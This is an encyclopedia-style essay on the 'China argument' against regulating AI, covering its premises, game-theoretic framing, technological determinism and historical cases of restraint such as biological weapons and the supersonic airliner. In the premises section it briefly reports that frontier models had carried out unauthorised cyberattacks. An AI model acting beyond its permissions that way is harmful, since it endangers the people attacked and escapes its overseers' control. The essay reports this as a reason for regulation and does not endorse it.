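# Inevitability and the China argument in AI regulation

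## The argument, its premises and its terms

The China argument is a common objection to regulating artificial intelligence (AI). People who make it say China will keep developing advanced AI whatever the United States does, so American limits would either achieve nothing or give China the lead. Politicians, companies and lobbyists have used it against measures as different as a privacy law and a complete stop to AI development.

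President Donald Trump stated the argument in its shortest form in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 21 September he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on social media, then gave a speech at the United Nations against any "globalist scheme to control" the technology, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

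### Four premises and a conclusion

The slogan leaves most of the reasoning unstated. Written out, with "we" for the United States and "the rival" for China, it runs:

1. The rival will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. So our restraint will not prevent it.
3. Restraint would cost us the lead.
4. It is worse if the rival leads.

Therefore, do not regulate.

Restraint here means any deliberate limit on AI development, whether a safety rule that slows it slightly or a complete halt. The lead is how many months one country's best models are ahead of the other's.

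Speakers usually state one or two of the premises and leave the audience to fill in the rest. House Speaker Mike Johnson relied on premise 3 when he rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development because China "will overlap us", according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relied on premise 4 when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. Premise 1 tends to go unstated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a common intuition that if the United States slows, China carries on at roughly the same rate until it takes the lead.

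Premise 1 matters more than its place in the background suggests. Premise 2 follows from it, and premise 3 also depends on it, because we lose the lead by slowing down only if the rival keeps moving. If Chinese developers slowed whenever American ones did, the gap between them would stay about the same.

Premise 2 applies only to restraint meant to keep advanced AI from existing, and many rules have a different purpose. A law that requires American developers to submit to audits, for example, is meant to make American systems less likely to do harm, and it can do that whether or not a Chinese company is building something comparable. By December 2026, frontier models, the most capable ones, had already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A rule that made such attacks rarer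 would have a benefit even if premise 2 were true.

There is also a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. Even if it is worse for the rival to lead, a regulator needs to know how much worse. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), accept that an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to prescription drugs, power plants and cars. To conclude "do not regulate" from the four premises, one must also assume that losing the lead would be worse than whatever harm the rule would have prevented.

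Defenders of the argument usually add an arms-race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states that one side must win. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan rests on the claim that the country with the largest AI industry will set world standards and gain the military and economic benefits. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a country that paused could find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the control of the People's Republic of China. Trump's version adds that winning would help deal with the technology's risks. If the stakes are that high, almost any rule that endangers the lead seems not worth adopting.

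### "Nobody can stop it" and "we cannot stop it alone"

People often state premise 1 as though it were a fact about technology rather than about China. This way of thinking is called inevitabilism, the belief, or the rhetorical claim, that a technology will arrive whatever people decide, so resisting it is pointless. Shoshana Zuboff used the word in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) for a conviction she found throughout Silicon Valley. She was writing about "ubiquitous computing", the plan to put networked sensors into homes, cars, streets and bodies and make money from the data.

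Between 2012 and 2015 Zuboff interviewed 52 data scientists and specialists in connected devices, from 19 companies, and asked each why so many people called this future inevitable. Nearly all thought the talk of inevitability disguised commercial aims. A marketing director told her that most consumers felt no need for the devices, and that Silicon Valley had decided they must be the next big thing so that its firms could grow. A senior engineer compared machine learning to a hammer and cheap sensors to a vast pile of nails. He said that anyone who had both would keep hammering "unless somebody makes you stop", and that the outcome was inevitable because nobody was there to do so.

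What the engineer described is inevitable only if no regulator intervenes. Zuboff likewise concluded that people built these systems and could control them but chose not to. In the journal *New Labor Forum*, Zuboff (2019) gave a small example of how that choice is obscured. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, answered a question about stored search histories by explaining that search engines "do retain this information for some time", although Google itself had decided to retain it.

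Her interviews are good evidence about why people in the industry talk this way, but weaker evidence about whether they are wrong, since a claim can suit the speaker and still be correct. Her setting also differs from that of the China argument in an important way, because a single legislature could have regulated most of the companies she studied, whereas the China argument involves two governments that cannot pass laws for each other.

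Speakers often conflate two different claims. "Nobody can stop it" means that no group of people, however large and well organised, could prevent advanced AI. "We cannot stop it alone" means only that one country's restraint is not enough while another country continues. Similarly, one fishing fleet cannot save a shared stock by staying in port, though all the fleets together could. Zuboff's reply that people made AI and can control it answers the first claim, but not the claim that Americans cannot stop it alone.

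The two claims also point to different policies. If nobody can stop advanced AI, treaties against it are as pointless as national laws. If a country only cannot stop it alone, the argument becomes an obvious reason to seek an agreement with its rival. Trump rejected that remedy in his speech at the United Nations. According to The Conversation, China's representative there, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council in the same month for "a consensus-based global governance framework", though a speech is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

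The phrase "whatever we do" in premise 1 obscures this difference. If it covers everything we might do, including offering the rival a deal, premise 1 is a very strong claim about China. If it covers only what we do on our own, the premise is much easier to defend but no longer rules out conditional restraint, which is holding back only while some condition is met, such as the rival holding back too.

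### Futility and jeopardy

The China argument belongs to an old family of objections to reform. The economist Albert Hirschman (1991), in *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, sorted them into three kinds. According to the perversity thesis, a reform worsens the condition it is supposed to remedy. According to the futility thesis, it will fail to "make a dent". According to the jeopardy thesis, it is not worth making because it endangers some earlier and precious accomplishment. A summary in The New York Review of Books gives Hirschman's verdict on all three as "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong". But objections of these kinds can still be right, so identifying an objection's type does not refute it.

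Premises 1 and 2 make up a futility argument: restraint changes nothing, because others will do what we refrain from doing. Premises 3 and 4 make up a jeopardy argument: restraint makes things worse, because the rival gains what we give up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, used both in two sentences in September 2026, which Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’* (2026) reprints: "A pause would not make America safer. It would hand the frontier to China." His first sentence denies that a pause has any benefit and his second gives its cost. (There is a trace of perversity too, if one thinks that AI under Chinese leadership would be less safe for everybody.)

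It helps to separate the futility and jeopardy arguments because different evidence bears on each. The futility argument depends on whether the rival's progress is independent of ours, while the jeopardy argument depends on how much of the lead a given rule would use up and what the lead is worth.

The two claims also conflict at full strength, because AI cannot be inevitable in every respect and also be a race that we might lose. If nothing we do affects the course of AI, then racing cannot affect it either, and regulation puts no lead at risk. If our choices can decide who leads, then the choice to regulate has effects too. Schmidt has argued along both lines. In a 2013 book, he and his co-author called many of the coming changes in digital technology inevitable. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* records that some years later, arguing against early AI regulation, he warned that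 it would "slow everybody down" and added that China was not stopping anything for the sake of rules. The remarks concern different technologies, so he did not strictly contradict himself, but if rules can slow AI down, then people have some control over it.

A defender can make the argument consistent by claiming that advanced AI is certain to arrive but that who gets there first is still open. This version is the one worth testing, but it still allows restraint to cause a delay. If China is a given number of months behind and keeps its pace, a complete halt in the United States would delay the world's first system of a given kind by up to that number of months. That effect is limited, but many people who favour restraint are asking only for time. In September, Amodei proposed that companies slow the growth of capabilities so that safety measures can keep up, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump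 claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. Saying that AI "will come anyway" does not answer a proposal of that kind. The opponent has to show that the delay would do more harm than good, which is the jeopardy argument.

### One number and two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show compactly where the disagreement lies. Each side can hold back or race. The table gives our payoffs, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for what follows. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles exchanged.

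| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 5 (prisoner's dilemma) or 3 (assurance game) | 2 |

If the rival races, we get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so we should race. This is the whole China argument, and it holds in both games. Under premise 1, the rival always races, so only the right-hand column applies. Premises 3 and 4 are the reasons we get less there by holding back than by racing.

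The games differ only when the rival holds back. Suppose racing ahead of a restrained rival is worth 5. That is more than the 4 we get from mutual restraint, so we race in this case too, and the rival reasons the same way. Both end up with 2 when both could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because each side gains by breaking its word, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties. A penalty of more than 1 point would make cheating worth less than mutual restraint.

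Now suppose that racing ahead of a restrained rival is worth only 3. Each side's best response to restraint is then restraint, which makes this an assurance game. Both sides may still race, but only because each doubts that the other will show restraint.

The number reflects whether we would rather be ahead alone or have both sides go carefully. Somebody who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything will say 5. Arbel and Tokson give reasons for a lower figure. They see no finish line in AI and note that discoveries leak. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining much about its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. If a lead lasts months, and the haste needed to get it produces unreliable systems, being ahead alone may be worth less than shared caution. They consider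 whether AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one, which would support a 5, but they doubt it because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still limit growth.

The number matters for premise 1 as well, because China has its own, which may differ from ours. If China's number is 5, China will race whatever we do, and premise 1 is true. If its number is 3, China will race only if it expects us to, and premise 1 is false.

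The 0 for holding back alone is also open to dispute. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down would reduce the American lead by less than many people think, because Chinese companies rely on following American ones. If holding back alone were worth more than 2 to us, we should hold back even if our rival raced.

### From a few per cent to a full stop

Real proposals fall between the table's two rows. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in Washington for measures ranging from a compulsory risk framework for the most advanced models, through mandatory kill switches, to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. One incoming member of Congress has called for a pause on AI development. ChinaTalk also distinguishes rules that slow the growth of capabilities, such as limits on computing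 power or on the use of AI to automate AI research, from rules that only delay a model's release, such as a requirement that companies hold back a finished model for safety tests.

People use the China argument against all of these measures and against much milder ones. Trump used it against ordinary state laws, writing in a post reported by Quartz that China "will easily catch us" unless a single federal standard replaces them. Lobbyists used it to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which is different from the moratorium on AI development that Johnson rejected. Navigating AI Risks lists earlier cases. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told a congressional hearing on privacy that American firms had to be free to innovate in areas such as facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a trade association for large technology companies made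 a similar argument against antitrust bills.

Premise 3 must be stronger against some items on that list than others. Suppose that reporting and testing rules slowed American developers by 3 per cent, or about eleven days a year. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind, so such rules would take about eighteen years to use up the lead, if nothing else changed. The 3 per cent is an assumption, and clumsy rules could slow developers much more, for instance by putting small, harmless models under the same duties as the largest ones. Even at 9 per cent, the lead would last about six years. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of the lead if China ignored it, and an indefinite halt would use up the rest and then leave American developers further and further behind.

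Some politicians who make the argument recognise this difference of scale. Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" the same weekend he ruled out a moratorium, Associated Press reported.

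## Will advanced AI be built whatever anyone decides?

The China argument would be strongest if nobody could stop advanced AI, because premise 1 would then be true whatever China's leaders wanted. That claim comes from technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic or under competitive pressure, and that choice has little effect on it. Determinists argue mainly that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them, and that societies that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose ground to those that accept it.

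### Inventions that turn up twice

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, as Kelly (2010) recounts in *What Technology Wants*. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have been the first to run an electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

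Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use the same kind of evidence to argue about AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells simulated work tasks for training AI models and aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, in an order that people discover rather than design. They point out that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day.

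These pairs show that one inventor's restraint would have achieved little. If Hall had lost interest in aluminium, the world would still have had the process that year. The pairs are much weaker evidence about what happens when everybody holds back, because hardly anybody was trying to. No government wanted to keep aluminium expensive. The pairs therefore support the claim that we cannot stop a technology alone far better than the claim that nobody can stop it.

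The list also can't include inventions that several people could have made but nobody did. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* mentions the famous examples, such as Newton and Leibniz with calculus or Darwin and Wallace with natural selection. However many such examples we collect, we can't use them to work out what share of possible inventions are made around the time they become possible.

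In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and a fair number of researchers are working on the problem. Governments and investors strongly influence the second condition. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model only about two years later, in 2022, because it chose to spend a very large sum on it.

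### Bostrom's conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful claim about the long run, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

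His reason is that neglected routes to a technology get easier. As instruments and general understanding improve, a technology that once needed a huge programme may need only a small one, or somebody may reach the same capability another way. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban on advanced AI. Today a ban would have to bind a few companies with enormous data centres, but if chips and training methods keep improving, it might later have to bind every university and medium-sized firm.

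Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture might be false and described two ways this could happen. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach. Or a capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even while other research continues, as would happen under a lasting ban on advanced AI.

The claim also has no date, so it would be just as true if people first built superintelligence in 2300 as in 2030. Bostrom added that the results could depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws in force when they do, and that people may obtain a capability without ever using it. The wheel is a good example of this last point. Barnett and colleagues include it among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but archaeologists have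 found no carts there, probably because the region had no large animals to pull them.

### Competition as a selector

Simultaneous invention explains why somebody will have an idea, but not why a society that dislikes the idea would have to adopt it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed an explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that works rather like natural selection. He called it military-economic adaptationism.

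Societies differ in the tools they use and how they organise themselves around them. Some combinations make a society richer or better at fighting. States compete for territory, trade and influence, so those with such an advantage tend to expand. The others decline, are conquered, or copy the winners to survive. Rulers who see this coming adopt the technology early, whatever they think of it. Eventually, the surviving societies all use similar powerful technologies, even if most of their people would have preferred a world without them.

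Fear of losing a war can be enough to make a country adopt new technology, even if it never loses one. In the 1630s Japan's rulers closed the country to most foreigners, and for two centuries they could neglect new weapons because no strong rival came near. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand trade. Within twenty years Japan had a new government, which was importing Western guns, railways and factories.

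Bertram had already argued in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* that more advanced technology raises a state's chance of surviving economic and military conflict. Milner and Solstad provide statistical evidence for this idea in *Technological Change and the International System*. They examined two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, which they attribute to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. But most countries adopt technology that others invented, so the study is weaker evidence about whether the few countries able to build a new technology must do so.

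Dafoe set limits on the theory, the most important being the scale at which it applies. Over centuries and across whole civilisations, competition removes the choices that make societies weak, so determinists are roughly right at that scale. Their critics are roughly right about periods of a few years within one country or laboratory, where people have much more freedom. The China argument is about this shorter scale because it concerns leads of months and laws that a legislature might pass this year.

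The mechanism also works only if competition is severe enough to punish a society that abstains, and if the technology gives its owner a real advantage soon enough to matter. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that AI meets the second condition. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly in a developer's own interest, and that the fact that companies are going fast does not prove otherwise.

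For advanced AI to be inevitable, rivals must also be unable to agree not to build it. In a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom noted that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others carried on until they could invade it or force it to reform. He wrote that a world order with a single decision-maker at the top would escape this because it would have no outside competitor. A treaty binding every country able to build a given technology would remove outside competition in that technology alone, for as long as they all kept to it.

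Barnett and colleagues believe that AI meets the conditions better than any earlier technology. They argue that machines could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind other countries. They expect the same pressure to defeat plans for AI that only assists workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or let others do it.

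### Germ weapons, fast airliners and edited babies

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, and by the late 1960s it had stocks of several germs and toxins. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability, partly because of the Soviet Union. President Richard Nixon gave up that capability in November 1969 without waiting for a Soviet promise. Officials doubted that the weapons would work predictably in battle, thought that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and worried that poorer countries would learn from an American programme a cheap way to kill on a large scale. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons but provides for no routine inspections.

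The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, as proponents of the China argument would expect a rival to do. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that the United States had given up biological weapons.

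The unverified promise failed badly, because the Soviet Union pressed ahead with its offensive programme, as the futility argument predicts. Yet the United States did not restart its own programme when it learned of the Soviet one, and nobody has identified a military loss that it suffered by abstaining. The harm that the jeopardy argument predicts did not follow, in large part because America had nuclear weapons. A country with no other deterrent might have felt obliged to start again.

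The supersonic airliner had much stronger backing. President John F. Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am took options on Concorde, the aircraft Britain and France were developing. Boeing won the design contract, airlines reserved more than a hundred aircraft, and officials forecast sales of about 500. Supporters warned that without a supersonic airliner of its own, the United States would lose its leadership in aviation to Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the programme's funding.

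Both rivals went ahead and were worse off for it. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months in 1977 and 1978. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France ever operated a fleet of them, and the British and French governments never recovered their development costs. Boeing sold its slower 747 all over the world. Concorde failed in the market, so a determinist can rightly reply that there was never much pressure to copy it. But the people who made the argument about rivals in 1971 did not know it would fail. They took their competitors' enthusiasm as evidence that a supersonic airliner was worth building.

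Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that later generations inherit the change. It became practical in the 2010s with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. People at risk of passing on a serious disease had a reason to want it, and so did clinics that could sell it. Dozens of countries forbid using it to start a pregnancy, and since 2015 Congress has stopped the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. Some people talked of a race with China. In 2016 the American immunologist Carl June predicted a "Sputnik 2.0", but he meant CRISPR treatments for existing patients, whose children would not inherit the changes.

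In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. China enforced the norm he had broken rather than treating his work as a lead over rival countries. The authorities halted his work, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A 2021 change to China's criminal law made it an offence to implant edited embryos.

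That is a counterexample to the idea that China takes up whatever the West refuses, but restraint was easy in this case. An edited child would give a state no advantage for twenty years, if ever, and the scandal embarrassed Beijing at once. Dafoe's mechanism predicts little pressure in such a case.

### Resisted temptations

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared advanced AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She listed other valuable technologies that people had slowed or avoided, including human cloning, genetically modified food and some kinds of medical research.

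Her group, AI Impacts, then looked for cases more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The definition excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money, since that is not evidence of restraint.

Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases, and his colleague Korzekwa drew lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). One case is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and Korzekwa puts its cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. No country has done it, and opposition from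 scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.

Another case is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and by Korzekwa's account, American safety rules made it about ten times as expensive to build. The last case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts estimates that this restraint led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. Its researchers therefore claim only that people sometimes hold back when the stakes are huge, not that holding back is always wise.

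Korzekwa attributes much of this to social norms backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its whole business. Regulators get blamed when they approve something harmful and get little credit when they approve something good, so they lean towards refusal. But norms can break quickly. For decades climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo. In 2006 the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published an article on it, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

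The sums involved make these cases sound more impressive than they are, because it is unclear who could have collected the money. Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month sooner, since demand would have been about the same. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects AI companies to be able to keep more of the value they create.

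The AI Impacts collection also can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds when people try it, because it lists technologies that people turned down. Ogburn and Thomas's list has the opposite defect, since it records inventions that several people made, and it can't provide that estimate either. Most of the cases on the AI Impacts list, including biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, are plausible examples that its researchers have not investigated.

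### Were any of them as tempting as AI?

Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job at a similar price. Human cloning, they argue, would take decades or centuries to give anybody a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They look instead at technologies with no good substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several states built despite efforts to limit their spread. In their view, when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, attempts to prevent its development will fail.

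A reader commenting on the online essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that politicians will find AI harder to restrict than nuclear power because AI pays off much faster. By the reader's account, a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later.

It is a good reply, and it weakens any direct inference from edited embryos to AI. But it risks being circular, because a determinist can call any technology that spreads powerful and any that people hold back not powerful enough. Determinists can avoid this only by judging how tempting a technology was from what people believed at the time. By that standard the supersonic airliner was very tempting, and the American programme still ended.

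How useful a technology is also depends partly on whether countries have held back from building it. Korzekwa notes that nuclear plants got cheaper in the usual way, as builders gained experience, until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, builders learned less, and costs rose, which is part of why nuclear power now looks easy to do without.

The determinists' own examples of failed restraint support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers, but Protestantism kept growing, helped by presses in places those monarchs did not rule. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which then spread over the internet. Each case is evidence that one government, or one group of them, cannot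 by itself contain something that others want and can easily copy.

Korzekwa expects the experience of nuclear power to carry over to AI better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that governments can track. The most capable models do need large data centres at present. But Korzekwa warns that an inspector who can recognise a reactor under construction may not be able to tell a data centre that trains a new AI from one that updates a search engine. A regime that worked as well as nuclear regulation could also still be inadequate, because a single AI system might endanger everybody, whereas the danger from reactors grows roughly in proportion to their number.

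In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects, more basically, that the Mechanize essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Kulveit accepts that humanity is not very good at this now. A civilisation that coordinated well could choose which technologies to pursue. Such an improvement is possible, but it does not help much if the decisions about AI fall within the next few years.

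### The price of waiting

Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use, but they deny that anybody can forgo it for good. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if people can still affect when the technology arrives. Their company has a commercial interest in an early arrival. That does not make them wrong, but they need a separate argument that sooner is better.

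*The inevitability fetish* argues that people who call AI inevitable often conflate the claims that we cannot stop it, that we should not stop it, and that we should speed it up. The last claim does not follow from the first. Death is also inevitable, but hardly anyone concludes that we should hasten it.

Barnett and colleagues separately argue that each year of delay means deaths that AI would have prevented, because they expect full automation to bring great wealth and cures that lengthen billions of lives. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough illustration, suppose advanced AI would immediately prevent a tenth of those deaths, so a one-year delay would result in 6 million more deaths. Suppose also that an AI disaster might kill all 8 billion people, and that safety work during the delay would reduce this risk. The delay would, on average, prevent more deaths than it causes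 if it lowered the risk by more than 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would have prevented every death that year, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

So anyone who takes the risk of such a disaster seriously, and thinks a year of work would reduce it a little, should accept quite expensive delays, while anyone who thinks the risk negligible should see delay as almost pure loss. The calculation leaves out the people who would have lived later and the poverty and illness that AI might relieve. Counting the first would favour caution, and counting the second would favour speed. The calculation also assumes that somebody uses the year to improve the safeguards. If nobody does, or if a more reckless developer catches up, a pause could leave the risk unchanged or higher.

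The benefits of getting advanced AI early are also uncertain. In the essay *Water Above the Ocean*, another self-described technological determinist argues that Barnett and colleagues have given no reason to expect automation to go well for ordinary people. In his view, if governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, citizens have to rely on the kindness of their rulers. Even someone who does not fear an AI disaster may therefore benefit from having time to settle who will own the machines and how people without jobs will live.

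Waiting also sacrifices less if existing AI still has plenty to offer. In *Stop AI march*, the novelist Robin Sloan repeats the common observation that if companies stopped developing new models immediately, businesses and researchers would still need decades to absorb the ones that exist. A halt would delay the cures that only stronger models could find, but scientists would keep the tools they already have.

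### When, in what form and with what safeguards

People have often changed when a technology arrived, sometimes by decades. The United States has gone more than fifty years without an offensive biological weapons programme. No American company has put a supersonic airliner into service since Congress voted in 1971 to stop funding one, although Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. That flight supports Bostrom's argument, because half a century of progress had made the neglected technology easier to develop.

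Governments have had even more influence over the form a technology takes. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease in late 2023, but both countries still forbid doctors to implant edited embryos. From 1973 the United States prohibited civilian supersonic flight over land, so Concorde could never compete on routes across the country. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago makes the corresponding case for AI, arguing against Mechanize that people can steer which kinds of technology come first. Developers might, for example, build tools that make workers more productive before agents that replace them. Competition may eventually favour the agents, as Barnett and colleagues say, but the order could still determine how well prepared people are.

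Safeguards are easier still, because they do not require anyone to give up a technology. France and the United States both built many nuclear reactors, but under different safety rules and at very different costs. Drug companies compete fiercely but still test their products on regulators' terms. So even if determinism is true, it is not an argument against audits or safety tests.

The record gives much less support to the hope of preventing advanced AI forever. Every case here is at most a few decades old, most of the technologies offered less than AI seems to, and the Soviet germ programme shows that a determined state can secretly violate a treaty that has no inspections. If research continues, it is reasonable to expect that somebody will build advanced AI eventually. But the China argument holds only if China would build it so soon that American restraint would gain no useful time. Whether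 China would take months or decades if the United States slowed down depends on China's chips, money and politics, which no general law of technology can predict.

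## The case that restraint would hand the lead to China

The strategic case against restraint is mainly a jeopardy argument, in which restraint puts the American lead at risk. A person can fear losing that lead without believing that advanced AI is inevitable. Supporters of the argument say that China is close enough behind to overtake the United States, and that the leader will gain military power, wealth and a large say over the world's technical standards. Their argument depends on the race still being open, since there would be no need to hurry if it were already won or lost. By August 2026 officials in the Trump administration were warning that Chinese companies were quickly closing the gap, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*.

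### From a commission's report to the White House

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at nearly all mental work. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get one first. With that comparison, the commission treated AGI as something a country must have before its enemies do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as an example of thinking they reject.

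Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case that June in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of a series of online essays. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up enormously. He argued that a country that reached this point a year or two before its rival might gain as large a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

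Vance brought the argument into government. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and he warned other countries against depending on technology from authoritarian states. That May an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. He then made his remark about being "enslaved" to Chinese AI, which he phrased as a question.

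The administration was more certain in July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". In a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, it called it "imperative" that America and its allies win, as they had won the space race. It promised to remove regulations that slowed companies down, but it did not treat all safety work as helping China, since it also wanted more research on controlling AI systems and more testing of models for threats to national security.

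In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. A lead depends on how fast each side moves, so a government can protect it by restricting a rival's access to advanced chips as well as by freeing its own companies from rules. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China could therefore support both strict safety rules at home and strict export controls.

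Trump emphasized freedom for American companies. Yeni Şafak reported that on 14 September he claimed people were debating AI only because the United States was so far ahead, and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose". Before meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) disagreed that China wanted the same and contrasted Trump's position even with Xi's.

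### What a lead could buy

The military argument depends on how fast AI improves other technologies. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. At that pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress. An army with weapons six years more advanced than its opponent's would have a real advantage, even if it was much smaller than the coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

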